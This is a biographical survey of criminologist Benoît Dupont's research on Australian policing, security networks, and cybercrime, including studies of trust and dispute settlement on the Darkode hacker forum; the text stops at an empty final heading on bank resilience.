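# Benoît Dupont, criminologist of policing, security networks and cybercrime

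## Who is Benoît Dupont, and how did he come to study the police?

Benoît Dupont is a professor of criminology at the Université de Montréal. He studies how public and private bodies provide security, how online criminals organise themselves and how institutions withstand attacks on their computers. He began by studying the police and turned to computers later. Cybersecurity is a subject for criminologists as well as engineers, because crimes such as email fraud raise questions criminologists have long studied about offenders, victims and whose job it is to respond. Dupont's *Bio*, last updated in February 2024, lists interests including the needs of online fraud victims, leadership within cybercrime groups, and partnerships between public and private bodies.

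Researchers in this field use "policing" to mean the work of keeping order and dealing with crime, whoever does it. The public police do much of this work, but private guards, a bank's fraud department and the members of a Neighbourhood Watch scheme do it too. The governance of security is the way public and private bodies decide who provides security, for whom, with what resources and under whose control. When a shopping centre hires guards, for example, its owner largely decides what they look out for, and a customer with a complaint may not know whom to take it to.

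Dupont has held Canada Research Chairs, which are federally funded, fixed-term professorships for researchers whom Canadian universities nominate. The fields of his chairs have changed with his research. According to his author page at Dunod, one of his publishers, he held a chair in security and technology from 2006 to 2016 and then one in cybersecurity. His current title is in cyber-resilience, an organisation's ability to keep working through a cyberattack, recover from it and adapt afterwards.

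### Education and the link with Toulouse

Dupont had a doctorate by February 2003, when the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, called him "Dr Benoit Dupont" at the top of his *Preserving Institutional Memory in Australian Police Services*. The public record does not settle where he earned it or in what subject, and his own *Bio* does not mention his education.

Dupont probably earned his doctorate in Toulouse, perhaps in political science, but the evidence is circumstantial. A contributor's note in *Corruption dans la police ?* (2001), an issue of the French internal security journal Les Cahiers de la sécurité intérieure, describes him as an associate researcher at the Centre d'Études et de Recherches sur la Police (CERP), a police research centre at the Toulouse Institute of Political Studies. His co-author in that isswas the political scientist François Dieu,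 whose curriculum vitae shows that he was the centre's deputy director from 1995 to 2005. In 2002 the Paris publisher L'Harmattan brought out Dupont's *Construction et réformes d'une police* (2002), a 389-page book on the formation and reform of the Australian police between 1788 and 2000. It belongs to a series listed on the library catalogue page *Collection Sécurité et société* (CiNii), whose editor, Jean-Louis Loubet del Bayle, was also the director of the CERP. French theses often become books of this kind, but neither the book nor the research post proves that Dupont earned a doctorate in Toulouse.

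### From Australian history to police technology

The earliest item on the website of Dupont's Canada Research Chair in Cybersecurity is a 1997 article on historical factors in Australian policing. In 1998 he published an article on the police, public demand and the internet, which was early for a criminologist to be writing about the internet. In 1999 he compared two Australian models for having outside bodies control police corruption, and in 2000 he critically examined crime mapping.

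Dupont continued his work on corruption in the article he wrote with Dieu for Les Cahiers de la sécurité intérieure, which reviewed research on Britain and also drew on American and Australian studies. Dieu and Dupont complained that specialists used "police corruption" for anything from bribes to racism. They found three kinds of conduct under the label: taking a reward for breaching a duty, breaking professional rules, and committing serious crimes. Some of the worst conduct brings the officer no money. In what the British call noble cause corruption, officers invent confessions or fabricate evidence, often against people the police already know as offenders, and justify it as making up for weak courts. Colleagues who share the frustration don't report them. (This is a fair argument for outside control, since internal discipline depends on someone inside speaking up.) Dieu and Dupont judged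 the amount of corruption in Britain to be fairly small, and saw the problem mainly as one of police legitimacy.

By the time the article appeared, Dupont was a lecturer in policing studies at Charles Sturt University, working from the New South Wales Police Academy in Goulburn. It is uncertain when he moved to Australia, but he was speaking at conferences there by 1999. The list of conference papers on his website, *Acte de Colloque*, includes one from Perth that September on what the 1998 football World Cup meant for law enforcement agencies. In December he presented "Policing in the information age: technological errors of the past in perspective" at a Canberra conference on the history of crime, policing and punishment.

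The Canberra conference led to a book, *Policing the Lucky Country* (2001), which Dupont edited with Mike Enders. It collects the conference's papers on policing and aims to teach trainee police some Australian history and culture so that they can respond more flexibly to the situations they meet. Dupont's chapter grew out of his Canberra paper and appears in the part on the origins of policing, near a discussion of how nineteenth-century political systems shaped democratic control of the police. Its title and placement suggest that Dupont judges the police's new information technology against the mistakes they made with earlier tools.

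Dupont's *Évaluer ce que fait la police* (2003), an article on measuring what the police do, discusses a belief that police managers came to hold in the 1970s and 1980s. They thought faster responses to emergency calls would solve the problem of catching offenders, because a car that arrived within minutes would find them still at the scene. Dupont treats this belief as a matter of faith that distorted police work by making response time a goal. By 1998, he adds, satellite positioning, computerised dispatch and digital mapping had brought the belief back into fashion.

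He went from Goulburn to the Australian National University in Canberra as a research fellow in the Research School of Social Sciences. The fellowship most likely began after the spring of 2001 and lasted about a year at most, because the journal note still lists him at Charles Sturt in the second quarter of 2001 and the byline of his 2003 article dates his Montréal professorship from June 2002. He was already known at Montréal's School of Criminology, where he had given a talk on the police and technology in March 2001.

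### Ten police commissioners

Dupont published two studies of Australia in 2003, after he had left the country. For the first, he listened to taped interviews with ten Australian police chiefs, some retired and some still in office. John Johnston, a former commissioner of the Tasmanian police, had interviewed them for an oral history that the Australian Institute of Criminology began in 1999. The Institute promised them confidentiality. Johnston's rank gave him access that academics are usually denied. In England, as Dupont recalls, the chief officers' association rejected the criminologist Robert Reiner's proposal for a similar study in 1979, and Reiner could not start until 1986. But a fellow commissioner may also accept an answer that an outsider would have questioned further.

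On average, the commissioners joined the police at 19.3, spent 31.75 years rising through the ranks and took the top job at 51.5. Those who had already retired did so an average of 8.25 years later. All ten were men. Christine Nixon became the first woman to head an Australian police force in 2001, in Victoria, after Johnston had finished his interviews. Very few of the commissioners had formal qualifications when they joined, though most took up academic study once they became commissioned officers. Many remembered the selection process for the top job as crude, with governments shaping the panels and personal connections helping candidates.

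Most of them thought political pressure on policing had become intense over the previous twenty years, but their own experience of it varied. Some were grateful to governments that had given them the money and legal powers they asked for, while one complained of "a total lack of understanding for the doctrine of the separation of power". Another said that no government is comfortable with an autonomous police, though Dupont notes that this is an extreme view.

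The commissioners agreed more about police unions. They described a love–hate relationship that nobody seemed able to get past, even though some of them had once sat on union executives. Most had tried consultation, but changes in federal industrial law and a more coordinated campaign by the unions through their national federation seemed to have made relations more hostile.

They were divided on outside oversight, the subject of Dupont's 1999 article. They generally preferred self-regulation, and one compared a force that behaves only under external supervision to a football team that trains only when the coach is watching. They also complained that outside regulators used cumbersome procedures and damaged officers' morale. But some acknowledged that the public had lost so much confidence in the police that only outside oversight could restore it. This admission deserves more weight than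 the complaints, because people under scrutiny have a reason to want less of it.

Ten interviews can't support much more than that, and these ten were uneven. They averaged about an hour, but one lasted more than two hours and another barely twelve minutes. Some commissioners, who had seen the questions in advance, read out written statements, which left little room for unplanned recollections. Dupont worked from notes he made on a first listening and called the findings preliminary, with full transcription and computer-aided analysis still to come. Because of the confidentiality promise, readers can't tell which force or government a quotation is about.

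Dupont wanted the interviews to continue with every commissioner who retired. He argued that each departure took knowledge out of the organisation, and that the loss was worst when the successor came from outside. Australia already published an annual compilation of police performance data, but it covered only totals. Each force remained a "black box" whose results readers could see without learning which internal practices had produced them.

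### Measuring what the police do

The second study, Dupont's article on police performance, is about that annual compilation. Governments had traditionally judged the police by recorded crime and by clear-up rates, the share of recorded offences that the police solve. Both are poor measures of police performance. Crime can fall because the economy improves or because parliament decriminalises something. Dupont cites an estimate that the police's own detective skill accounts for only about 3 per cent of the clear-up rate, and information from victims and witnesses for the other 97. The police also produce these figures themselves, usually with no competitor to contradict them.

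In 1993 the Australian prime minister and the heads of the states and territories agreed to compare their public services. Each state runs a single police force, so its citizens cannot choose a different one, and the comparison was meant to substitute for market competition. Dupont doubted that the comparison worked this way for citizens, who can seldom move to another state for better policing and who vote only every few years. He thought it mainly helped ministers, by giving them a source of information about their police other than the police chief.

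The version he examined had 29 indicators, 22 of effectiveness and 7 of efficiency. Effectiveness is how far the results match the policy's goals, while efficiency concerns the resources used to produce a service, regardless of the results. A force can have either one without the other. If officers write more parking tickets in a day, each ticket costs less, but the roads are no safer. Specialised riot units may be effective at keeping a demonstration peaceful, but inefficient if talks with the organisers would have kept it just as calm for far less money.

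The working group behind the system, on which the police forces had representatives, sorted most of the indicators under four kinds of police activity.

| Activity | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| General public safety | Reported crimes, reporting rates, victimisation rates, fear of crime, concern about crime | Cost per inhabitant |
| Criminal investigation | Investigations finalised within 30 days, stolen vehicles recovered | Cost per inhabitant |
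| Road safety | Deaths, hospital admissions, self-reported speeding, drink-driving and seat-belt use, concern about road safety | Cost per inhabitant and per registered vehicle |
| Criminal proceedings | Deaths in custody, guilty verdicts, mediation for young offenders | Cost per person, damages paid by the police |

The rest described the whole organisation, including the satisfaction of people who had dealt with the police and the access of women and minorities to police jobs.

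Dupont credited the system with drawing on sources outside the police, such as surveys and the national statistics office, but his first complaint was about what it left out. By the managers' own account, about 40 per cent of Australian police work was proactive, started by officers themselves rather than in response to a call, and the indicators could measure this only roughly. Prevented crimes can't be counted, so a force that invested in prevention would look worse than one that concentrated on detecting crimes. Officers also leave some incidents unrecorded, such as when they settle a quarrel between neighbours by talking or ignore an offence because their shift is about to end.

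Some of the data were bad. The system credited local forces with arrests that federal police or a state crime commission had made on their territory, and it counted wrongful arrests as successes. States were also hard to compare. Western Australia had 4,700 officers for more than two and a half million square kilometres, so a high cost per inhabitant there is weak evidence of poor management.

Better statistics might fix much of this, but Dupont was more worried that people change their behaviour when they are measured, drifting towards whatever the indicators count. Some even cheat. He cites the head of New York's transit police, who had to resign in 1998 over a scheme that relabelled subway crimes as street crimes so that they became another department's responsibility. Politicians also distort the numbers when they respond to news of terrible results by rushing money and staff to the force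 concerned, because the data then show high spending alongside poor performance. Dupont showed how the rankings could mislead, but he did not establish which forces had been ranked wrongly or estimate how large any of these effects was in Australia. He thought it unrealistic to put a figure on how far evaluation changes police practice.

He proposed keeping the indicators as a first check on a force's general health, and following up with sociological or ethnographic studies of particular programmes to find out how they worked.

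Better data about the police would not resolve one of his objections. Researchers had begun to write of "nodal governance", in which the police are one provider of security among several and are no longer responsible for all of it. Dupont concluded that the results credited to a police force are partly the work of a network. If burglaries fall in a district where the council runs a prevention scheme and the shops employ guards, a table with one row per police force cannot show who caused the fall.

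## What did he study and build in Montréal between 2002 and 2016?

Dupont joined the Université de Montréal's School of Criminology in June 2002. He soon began working out how to describe all the bodies that share security work with the police, a problem he had been left with after the Australian performance tables. He published his answer in 2004, while an assistant professor, and was an associate professor by the time he and Jennifer Wood brought out a book on the subject in 2006.

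### The theory of security networks

Dupont (2004), in *Security in the age of networks*, argued that networks of public and private actors produce security. He examined existing arrangements and set aside the usual debate about who ought to provide security. In that debate, some writers defended the state as guardian of the general interest, while others favoured a range of providers in something closer to a market. Dupont found networks in both English-speaking and continental European societies.

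Dupont defined a security network as a set of institutions, organisations, communities or individuals linked to one another to authorise or provide security, for their own benefit or someone else's. He calls each member a node. The definition separates authorising from providing because different bodies often do each. For instance, a city council may authorise patrols and pay a guard company to carry them out.

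Dupont distinguished four types of network. Local networks deal with crime in a town or neighbourhood, institutional ones link agencies within a country, and international ones cross borders. Informational networks carry data between their members. The types can overlap because the first three are defined mostly by where a network operates and the last by what it carries.

One of Dupont's examples is the Amber alert, a system for finding abducted children. Thousands of volunteers download a screensaver, which the police use after an abduction to broadcast details of the child and the abductor. People nearby also get the alert through email and news tickers. The police control the message, but they depend on people they don't employ and can't order to take part.

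Dupont borrowed the idea of capital from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to explain why some members of a security network get their way more often than others, which a list of members and links does not explain. Economic capital is money, political capital is influence over government, cultural capital is expertise, social capital is useful relationships, and symbolic capital is authority that other people recognise. Each member uses whatever capital it has to improve its position.

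In *Securitizing capital* (2016), the anthropologists Diphoorn and Grassiani give the example of a private security officer with friends at the local police station. The friendships are social capital, and they make the officer more likely to have political capital too, although they are worth little outside security work. A guard company could get a similar advantage by spending economic capital to hire a retired police commander, which would bring it the commander's contacts, knowledge of the force and some of the respect that goes with the rank. If the city then asked the company to help write its safety plan, the company would have political capital as well. The police would keep all their legal powers, but the company would have more say over who gets protection.

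The scheme is better at explaining such a result afterwards than at predicting it, because nobody can measure respect and money on the same scale. Diphoorn and Grassiani note that other researchers have added "bodily capital" and "force capital" to the list. These additions suggest that the original five kinds gave too little weight to physical force, which is a large part of what distinguishes security from other services.

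Dupont did not assume that members of a network were equal or willing partners. Supporters of public–private partnership often said that the government should "steer" while others "rowed". In an endnote, Dupont said he was surprised that nobody had yet compared this to the galleys, where the captain set the course and chained rowers were flogged when they tired.

### A survey of security managers

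Two years later he tried to map a real network. For *Delivering Security Through Networks* (Dupont, 2006), he surveyed security managers in a metropolitan area, most likely Montréal. Their 47 organisations employed 17,480 people, a little over a fifth of whom were the 3,900 officers of a municipal police service. The sample also included a few large guard companies, with just over 1,000 employees.

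Dupont asked the managers about their contacts with other security organisations, using nine variables that covered the nature and frequency of these contacts. Such answers let a researcher map the ties between organisations and see which ones are central. Nobody had founded this network, and its members did not necessarily know they belonged to one, so the only way to find it was to ask about individual relationships.

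The police helped to shape the network, sometimes deliberately and sometimes as a side effect of their ordinary work. But the other members did not wait for the police to tell them what their security problems were or how to solve them. Private providers sometimes tried to get the police to use public resources on private problems, while the police seemed less skilled at using private resources for public safety.

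This last difference matters most for the governance of security. If a company persuades detectives to investigate thefts from it first, other victims wait longer, and the company's customers may never learn that taxpayers covered part of the cost.

The survey measured contacts, not their results, so it can't show whether the well-connected organisations were safer. Because Dupont chose respondents to represent the kinds of organisation his team had come across, any kind the team had missed would also be missing from the map.

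### Does security need the state as an anchor?

The best-known objection to this way of thinking comes from Ian Loader and Neil Walker, who were criticizing nodal governance, a theory from Clifford Shearing and others that Dupont's work closely resembles. Loader and Walker argued that the state should have priority over other providers and act as an "anchor", so that security remains a public good and doesn't go mainly to those who can pay. Dupont's survey gives them some support, since private bodies were better at drawing on the police than the police were at drawing on them.

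Diphoorn and Grassiani, who did fieldwork in Kenya, Jamaica and Israel, answer that the objection comes from a focus on state police and often does not match the facts, especially in former colonies. They write that people in Kenya and Jamaica widely regard the police forces, which date from British colonial rule, as corrupt and poorly trained. This answers only part of the objection, because Loader and Walker were arguing about what the state ought to do, and a bad police force doesn't refute that. It does mean that relying on the state may be poor advice for someone in Nairobi who needs protection now.

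Dupont had already studied places where the state may be too weak to govern security. His paper with Shearing and the criminologist Peter Grabosky, *The governance of security in weak and failing states*, came out in a journal in 2003. It appeared again in a 2006 collection on crime and security, according to *Chapitres de livre*, the list of book chapters on Dupont's website.

He also gave his critics a platform in *Democracy, Society and the Governance of Security* (2006), which he edited with Wood, with contributors including both Shearing and Loader. Wood and Dupont wanted to join explanatory theory, about how the world is, to normative theory, about how it ought to be. This was a sensible aim for a field in which researchers could describe a network in detail without saying whether it was fair. They said they would be content with a modest contribution to that aim.

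Other critics doubted that the theory described the world well enough. Adam White argued that the nodal view gives too much weight to economic causes and too little to political ones. Diphoorn and Grassiani complained that research on security networks neglects physical objects, such as cameras and firearms, and cases where providers are not connected. They also found that it takes a top-down view of organisations and misses the motives of the people inside them. Dupont himself had raised a similar worry in 2006, that talk of "nodes" makes each provider look separate, when the owner of a security company may also belong to a neighbourhood watch.

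His fullest assessment of the theory came more than a decade after the original article. *Policing Across Organisational Boundaries* (Dupont, Whelan and Manning, 2019) collected six articles from a 2017 journal issue, including one in which Dupont and the Australian criminologist Chad Whelan reviewed network research. Their search found more than 500 articles. They excluded those that dealt only with criminal or covert networks or treated networks superficially, along with much of the work on two-party partnerships, which left 117 articles, books and chapters from 2004 to 2015.

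Whelan and Dupont found that 37 per cent of these works used "network" only as a metaphor, to suggest that various bodies were connected, and cited one of Dupont's own publications as an example. About four in five of the works relied on qualitative methods such as interviews, and only 4 per cent were purely quantitative. None examined a network made up entirely of private bodies. Forty-six works were about urban security, and only seven were about cybercrime.

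In 2004 Dupont had asked for case studies from many places and for evidence of how networks affect security. Researchers produced plenty of case studies, though mostly in English-speaking countries. Only two of the 117 works tried to quantify a network's effectiveness. Researchers had therefore gained a vocabulary from the theory, but still had little reason to believe that networks make people safer.

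Whelan and Dupont proposed replacing the old types of network with four based on function: exchanging information, generating knowledge, solving problems and coordinating members. This makes evaluation easier because researchers can assess whether a network performs its function, such as delivering useful information, whereas an old type such as "local" doesn't specify a function. They also wanted researchers to specify exactly who a network's members are and what links them. Interpol, for example, can be a single node in one study and a network in another.

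The review does not settle the dispute about the state. In the book's introduction, Dupont and colleagues raise a related concern when they discuss a Norwegian study of an organised crime investigation in which several agencies pooled their powers and shared information informally. The arrangement was practical but strained the usual means of holding agencies to account. The editors point out that legislators have often put boundaries between agencies on purpose, to keep the government from overreaching, so more links between agencies can endanger citizens as well as help them.

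Dupont was wary of the same enthusiasm in counter-terrorism. In *Security networks and counter-terrorism* (2015), he examined the limits of the slogan that "it takes a network to fight a network". Terrorists may gain from a loose structure because they have to hide, but government agencies have different needs, including a clear record of who decided what.

### Brodeur and other collaborators

In Montréal, Dupont worked closely with Jean-Paul Brodeur, a criminologist who studied the police. Their article *Knowledge workers or "knowledge workers"?*, listed in *Publications 2006*, dealt with the fashionable idea that police officers are knowledge workers who turn masses of data into criminal intelligence, which makes the police effective. Dupont later recalled that Brodeur had made his scepticism about the literature on this idea very plain.

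Brodeur died in April 2010, and Dupont wrote the introduction to his last article, *Confiance, expertise et police* (Brodeur and Dupont, 2011). In it, Brodeur considers two ways for the police to win trust. One is community policing, which tries to bring officers closer to the public. The other is to be trusted as experts, like doctors, who enjoy great trust because people believe in their expertise, even though they rarely consult the public. If the police try to earn trust as experts, they may move away from the public, contrary to the aim of community policing.

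Brodeur also warned that it is almost impossible to tell how fully a police force has adopted a reform. Most officers carry on as before, and detectives may not change anything. By one early estimate, one officer in 500 was enough to staff a problem-solving team. Dupont had met the same difficulty with the Australian performance tables.

Several of Dupont's other collaborations compared police or security work across countries and institutions. He wrote *Les polices au Québec*, a book on the province's police forces, with Émile Pérez. He also studied security inside companies with Frédéric Ocqueteau, a French researcher who was a visiting professor in Montréal in autumn 2008. *Gérer les risques dans l'entreprise vulnérable* (Ocqueteau and Dupont, 2013) compares interviews with risk managers in Paris and Montréal. The two teams had begun their studies without coordinating, which makes it harder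 to tell national differences from differences in method.

Samuel Tanner, who had written his doctorate under Brodeur on armed bands in the former Yugoslavia, worked with Dupont on police serving abroad. Their 2015 article, listed in the Chaire de recherche du Canada en Cyber-résilience's *Articles*, presents the perspective of Canadian officers who served in the United Nations mission in Haiti. It extended Dupont's interest in weak states to the officers who work in them.

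### Running the CICC

Brodeur also directed the International Centre for Comparative Criminology (CICC), which dates from 1969 and grew out of a partnership between the Université de Montréal and the International Society of Criminology. Its members come from criminology, psychology, law, philosophy and other disciplines, and study how societies control criminal behaviour and how public, private and community bodies respond to it. The centre had 34 regular researchers from six Québec universities and six public or semi-public bodies, plus 81 collaborators in Canada and abroad (CICC, 2011). In a directory of its student researchers, Dupont called it the largest group of its kind in the French-speaking world (CICC, 2011).

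The centre trains researchers as well as employing them. In 2008 it offered two postdoctoral grants of $30,000 a year to young scholars from French-speaking countries, and smaller grants to help students collect data or finish a thesis. Dupont and Brodeur jointly supervised one of the recipients, Massimiliano Mulone, whose doctorate was about private security and the police.

Dupont first ran the CICC as interim director, the title under which he signed its winter 2008 newsletter. By that autumn, Brodeur had won re-election and thanked him in the newsletter for filling in. Dupont was director in his own right by autumn 2010, so his term probably began after Brodeur's death that April. He still held the post at the end of 2011, but the public record does not make clear when he left.

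Much of the job was administration. In the CICC's *Bulletin d'information du Centre international de criminologie comparée* (2010), Dupont describes a 1,111-page application to Québec's fund for social research. He used the occasion to reorganise the centre's research under two headings, intervention (what practitioners do) and regulation (the laws, norms and policies that shape their work). Researchers no longer had to belong to a single team. The centre also began changing its statutes to give the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières a formal share in the centre, and it became an interuniversity centre in 2011.

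Ten researchers joined in the months before that bulletin, five of them from outside the universities. One was Michelle Côté, the head of research at the Montréal police. In November 2010 the centre and the police signed an agreement to make joint studies easier and give researchers access to police data. Researchers who rely on a police force for data may, however, hesitate to criticise it.

In January 2011 the centre announced a one-year, $160,000 contract from Québec's justice ministry for Dupont and Pierre Tremblay to study the victims of street gangs. In CICC's autumn 2011 *Bulletin*, Dupont wrote that training young researchers remained a priority despite shrinking funds. The same issue carried congratulations to him on the Beccaria prize, which he received at a joint congress of Québec's criminology society and the Canadian Criminal Justice Association.

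### The first chair and the turn to online surveillance

Dupont also held his first Canada Research Chair from 2006 to 2016. Dunod lists it under security and technology, but in 2011 Dupont signed his introduction to Brodeur's article as the holder of the chair in "security, identity and technology", and the CICC used the same name that year. The longer name is better for 2011 at least, since Dupont himself used it while he held the chair. Dunod's version may be an abbreviation or a later title.

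The chair focused on how technological change affects people's security. Dupont had been writing about police technology since the 1990s, and in a 2005 chapter he called the relationship between technology, national defence and internal security a dysfunctional *ménage à trois*. The chair gave him a reason to look beyond the tools the police and army used.

He did so in *Hacking the Panopticon* (2008), a chapter on what he called "distributed online surveillance and resistance". The Panopticon was a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not tell when he was looking, so they had to behave as if he always was. Writers on surveillance have long used it as a model of how a few people can control many.

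The internet fits this model badly because companies, governments and private individuals can all watch one another without a single tower, and the people being watched can hide or watch back. The Amber alert screensaver in Dupont's 2004 article was already a small case of distributed surveillance, since the police asked thousands of computer owners to keep a lookout. Online, similar tools are available to people with no connection to the police.

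Dupont soon also worked on cybercrime policy. In January 2011 the CICC was circulating a film of a talk he had given at Parliament in Ottawa on whether Canada should fight cybercrime by military means or through the courts.

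## What has his research on cybercrime and cyber-resilience found?

Cybercriminals have built a large industry of coders, managers and marketplaces, even though they can't ask a court to enforce a deal and can't easily use force online. Someone who sells stolen bank details may not know the buyer's name or even their country. The Oxford sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus argues in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025) that one would expect criminals in this position to work alone or in very small groups. In much of his research on cybercrime, Dupont studies how they manage to cooperate, and a good part of his findings concern failed cooperation. His research on cyber-resilience is about their targets, mainly banks and other financial institutions, which have to keep working when an attack gets through.

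### Reputation among hackers

An early chapter, *Skills and trust* (Dupont, 2013), used communication logs from seized computers to examine the norms and practices of ten hackers who had offended together. Such logs have an advantage over interviews because they record hackers talking to each other rather than explaining themselves to a researcher. Lusthaus cites the chapter when he describes how hackers attack one another by flooding a computer with traffic to knock it offline, which is one of the few punishments available to people who never meet.

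Dupont (2016), in *Les liens faibles du crime en ligne*, examined distrust in two communities of malicious hackers, including a network that authorities dismantled in Québec in 2008. He argued that other researchers often underestimate the problem of trust. A profitable scheme needs several kinds of expertise, so hackers have to find partners, exclude those who seem unreliable and keep the rest.

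Large hacking forums try to help members judge whom to trust by using ratings, much as auction sites do. In *The ecology of trust among hackers*, Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2016) analysed 449,478 ratings that members of the largest such forum had given over 27 months. The ratings covered 29,985 people, an average of about 15 each, but only 2.4 per cent of the members, around 720 people, took part in 75 per cent of the exchanges. A hacker checking on an ordinary member would therefore often have found few ratings. Activity is similarly concentrated on legitimate forums.

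### Getting into Darkode

Dupont's best-known data come from Darkode, an invitation-only marketplace where English-speaking hackers traded malicious software, stolen databases and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It ran from 2007 until American law enforcement closed it in 2015. A US Attorney called it the most sophisticated English-speaking forum for criminal hackers in the world. Researchers could hardly have joined it without deceiving its members, but in April 2013 a French hacker called Xylitol published thousands of screenshots of its discussions.

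A newcomer entered Darkode as a guest, with temporary access to only the marketplace. The guest then wrote an introduction and made a case for permanent admission. Successful applicants became "Fresh Fish" and could rise to Level 1 and Level 2 as they built a track record. Moderators and four administrators ranked above them.

In *Darkode*, Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017) examined how 344 potential members of the hacker forum introduced themselves and whether careful selection made traders trust each other more. They found that trust was still hard to establish and that suspicion and accusations were common. Even hackers with a reputation for success had trouble making money from malicious software and stolen data.

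Dupont then studied the failed applicants with the criminologist Thomas Holt. *Exploring the factors associated with rejection from a closed cybercrime community* (Holt and Dupont, 2018) treated rejection as a possible case of "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders keep offending but take precautions against getting caught. An unsuitable recruit could endanger everyone on the forum, so members turned away applicants they considered too risky. The statistical analysis linked rejection to how members perceived an applicant's engagement with the hacker community and the cybercrime market.

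However, Darkode accepted the vast majority of candidates. Those who were safe to admit were also not necessarily honest in business. A skilled hacker with a long criminal record is unlikely to be an undercover police officer, but may still keep a customer's money. This may partly explain why the vetting did so little for trust.

Dupont and Holt continued to work together in 2023, writing two articles for a journal's special issue on the human factor in cybercrime, according to the *Benoit Dupont* page of the computer science bibliography dblp.

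### How cybercriminals settle a dispute

In *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks*, Dupont and Lusthaus (2021) analysed all 160 disputes in the leaked "scammers" section of Darkode, where members could publicly accuse one another. The disputes run from 2009 to March 2013. The administrators' guidelines, posted in July 2009, told members to talk to the other party first and to complain only if they had proof, such as chat logs. Members who preferred privacy could write to a moderator instead.

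In one of them, a member called Fcorp accused another, Palgue, of failing to refund him. Anyone could comment on a complaint, and a third member wrote that Palgue owed him money too, for 30,000 hijacked computers. An administrator added Palgue to the list of members with a bad reputation. Palgue replied that he had completed many deals without complaint and that exceptional circumstances, probably a downturn in business, were delaying his payments. Fcorp seems to have believed him, because he closed the thread by telling Palgue to hurry with the money. Dupont and Lusthaus do not report whether Palgue paid him.

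Only 23.1 per cent of disputes reached a clear outcome. The accused was banned in about one case in eight and had to make up the loss, usually with a refund, in about one in ten. Some of the other threads turned into exchanges of insults, and administrators locked a few of them to stop the fighting. No appointed judge heard the cases, but the accused gave their side in 38.1 per cent of them, and other members added an average of 16.8 posts to each complaint.

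Administrators took part in 76.9 per cent of the disputes, but often only to give an opinion. Dupont and Lusthaus report that 68.6 per cent of disputes received little or no help from administrators. This figure is too high because it adds a percentage of all disputes to a percentage of only those that administrators joined. The correct share is about 58 per cent, which is still a majority.

At least 57 per cent of the complaints were about sellers, and only 7.5 per cent were about buyers. Many sellers probably demanded payment in advance to protect themselves, which also gave them the chance to take the money and disappear. Guests made half of the complaints and were the subject of just over half. They had less reputation to lose by cheating and less experience in spotting cheats. But junior members may also have been afraid to accuse senior ones, and most accusations against high-ranking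 members came from people of fairly high rank.

The disputes were mostly over small sums. Among the 74 that mentioned an amount, the median loss was $300 and the mean $1,175. The smallest was $20, for access to a section of another hacking forum, and the largest was $18,000. Yet one Darkode member, a Russian known as Paunch, reportedly made $50,000 a month from his sales there and on other forums. Dupont and Lusthaus suggest that successful members may have chosen their partners more carefully, or made their money from many small deals. They also consider whether Darkode was less elite than its reputation suggested.

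They regard 160 disputes as a lot for a forum that vetted its members. But that is about three a month, and nobody knows how many deals the members made in that time, so the share that led to disputes could have been high or low.

The other 76.9 per cent of complaints could still be useful, because a complaint on Darkode could warn off future customers even if the administrators never ruled on it. Dupont and Lusthaus compare the forum to the medieval Champagne fairs, where private judges had little power over merchants from distant places but kept records of who had cheated, which other merchants could consult before making a deal. Darkode members posted some complaints purely as warnings, including about people who traded only on other forums.

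Banned members could come back under a new name, a weakness that exclusion from a medieval fair did not have. One person drew six complaints under five linked identities. Other members often recognized someone who had returned, but sometimes only after someone else had lost money.

The findings on how hackers come to trust each other could help detectives pose as hackers more convincingly, or damage hackers' relationships so that deals become slower and more expensive. This might be worthwhile when offenders live where police cannot arrest them.

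### What the leaked records leave out

The Darkode leak did not include private messages, so it leaves out complaints that members took straight to a moderator and any settlement or revenge that followed a public dispute. The public threads were also hard to interpret because the hackers wrote in slang and left out facts that both sides knew, and administrators sometimes posted as guests. Software could not read the screenshots reliably, so two research assistants coded them by hand and reviewed each other's work. Dupont and Lusthaus then checked samples, but they accept that some of the coding remained subjective.

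Nobody on Darkode had agreed to take part in research. Dupont and Lusthaus removed login details, internet addresses and information about victims. They kept members' nicknames because these cannot easily be linked to real people, except those already convicted in court.

Forum records also miss the criminals who avoid forums. Lusthaus has tried to fill this gap by combining the Darkode data, which Dupont shared with him, with court documents and interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals. He did the fieldwork in 20 countries over seven years. One former offender told Lusthaus that he used forums more or less as a last resort, because of the risk of being cheated, and preferred people recommended by his existing partners. If other capable offenders do the same, research on forums makes cybercriminals look more distrustful than they are, because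 it leaves out their steadiest partnerships. Interviews have a different bias, since former criminals may flatter themselves, but both kinds of evidence indicate that reputation is important.

### Following the money in click fraud

Dupont has also studied ways to make cybercrime less profitable. Online advertisers often pay for each click on an advertisement, and several companies may share the payment. In click fraud, malicious software on a hijacked computer does the clicking, so the advertiser pays for clicks that no person made, and part of the money goes to the fraudster.

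*Follow the traffic* (Faou, Lemay and colleagues, 2016), whose eight authors included Dupont and Décary-Hétu, examined how fraudsters operate within the advertising business. The researchers hoped to find points where someone could break the chain that turns false clicks into income. The security industry had concentrated on finding and removing the malicious software.

A related conference talk by some of the same researchers, without Dupont, explains how to look for such points. A false click reaches the advertiser through a series of intermediaries, each of which redirects it to the next. The researchers recorded these chains of redirections and joined them into a map of who passes traffic to whom. In *The Good, The bad & The Ugly*, Faou reports that several important intermediaries appeared on the maps for two families of malicious software, Boaxxe and Ramdo, and that one advertising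 network provider seemed to be the main actor in each. The data on the malicious software came from two security companies, ESET and Dell SecureWorks, according to the slides by Faou, Calvet and colleagues (2016).

Legal, technical or commercial pressure on a few companies could therefore hurt more than one group of fraudsters. An advertising company with a business to protect is also easier to find and threaten than an anonymous programmer. But the map shows only where the traffic went at the time. Fraudsters who lose one intermediary may switch to another, and cutting one off is the only way to learn how quickly they would switch.

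The idea fits Dupont's argument that year about botnets, which click fraud often depends on. In an article listed on his *Publications* page, he stressed the limits of law enforcement against large-scale cybercrime and the promise of "polycentric" regulation, meaning control by many centres of authority at once. He was applying his theory of security networks to a problem in which private companies own most of the equipment. He later studied criminal money more directly, co-authoring a 2019 study of ransomware payments in Bitcoin.

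His book *Cybercriminalité* covers digital risks more broadly. According to press reviews quoted by Dunod, he offers a way to think about how complex and varied these risks are and makes concrete proposals for making users safer.

### Keeping a bank running during an attack

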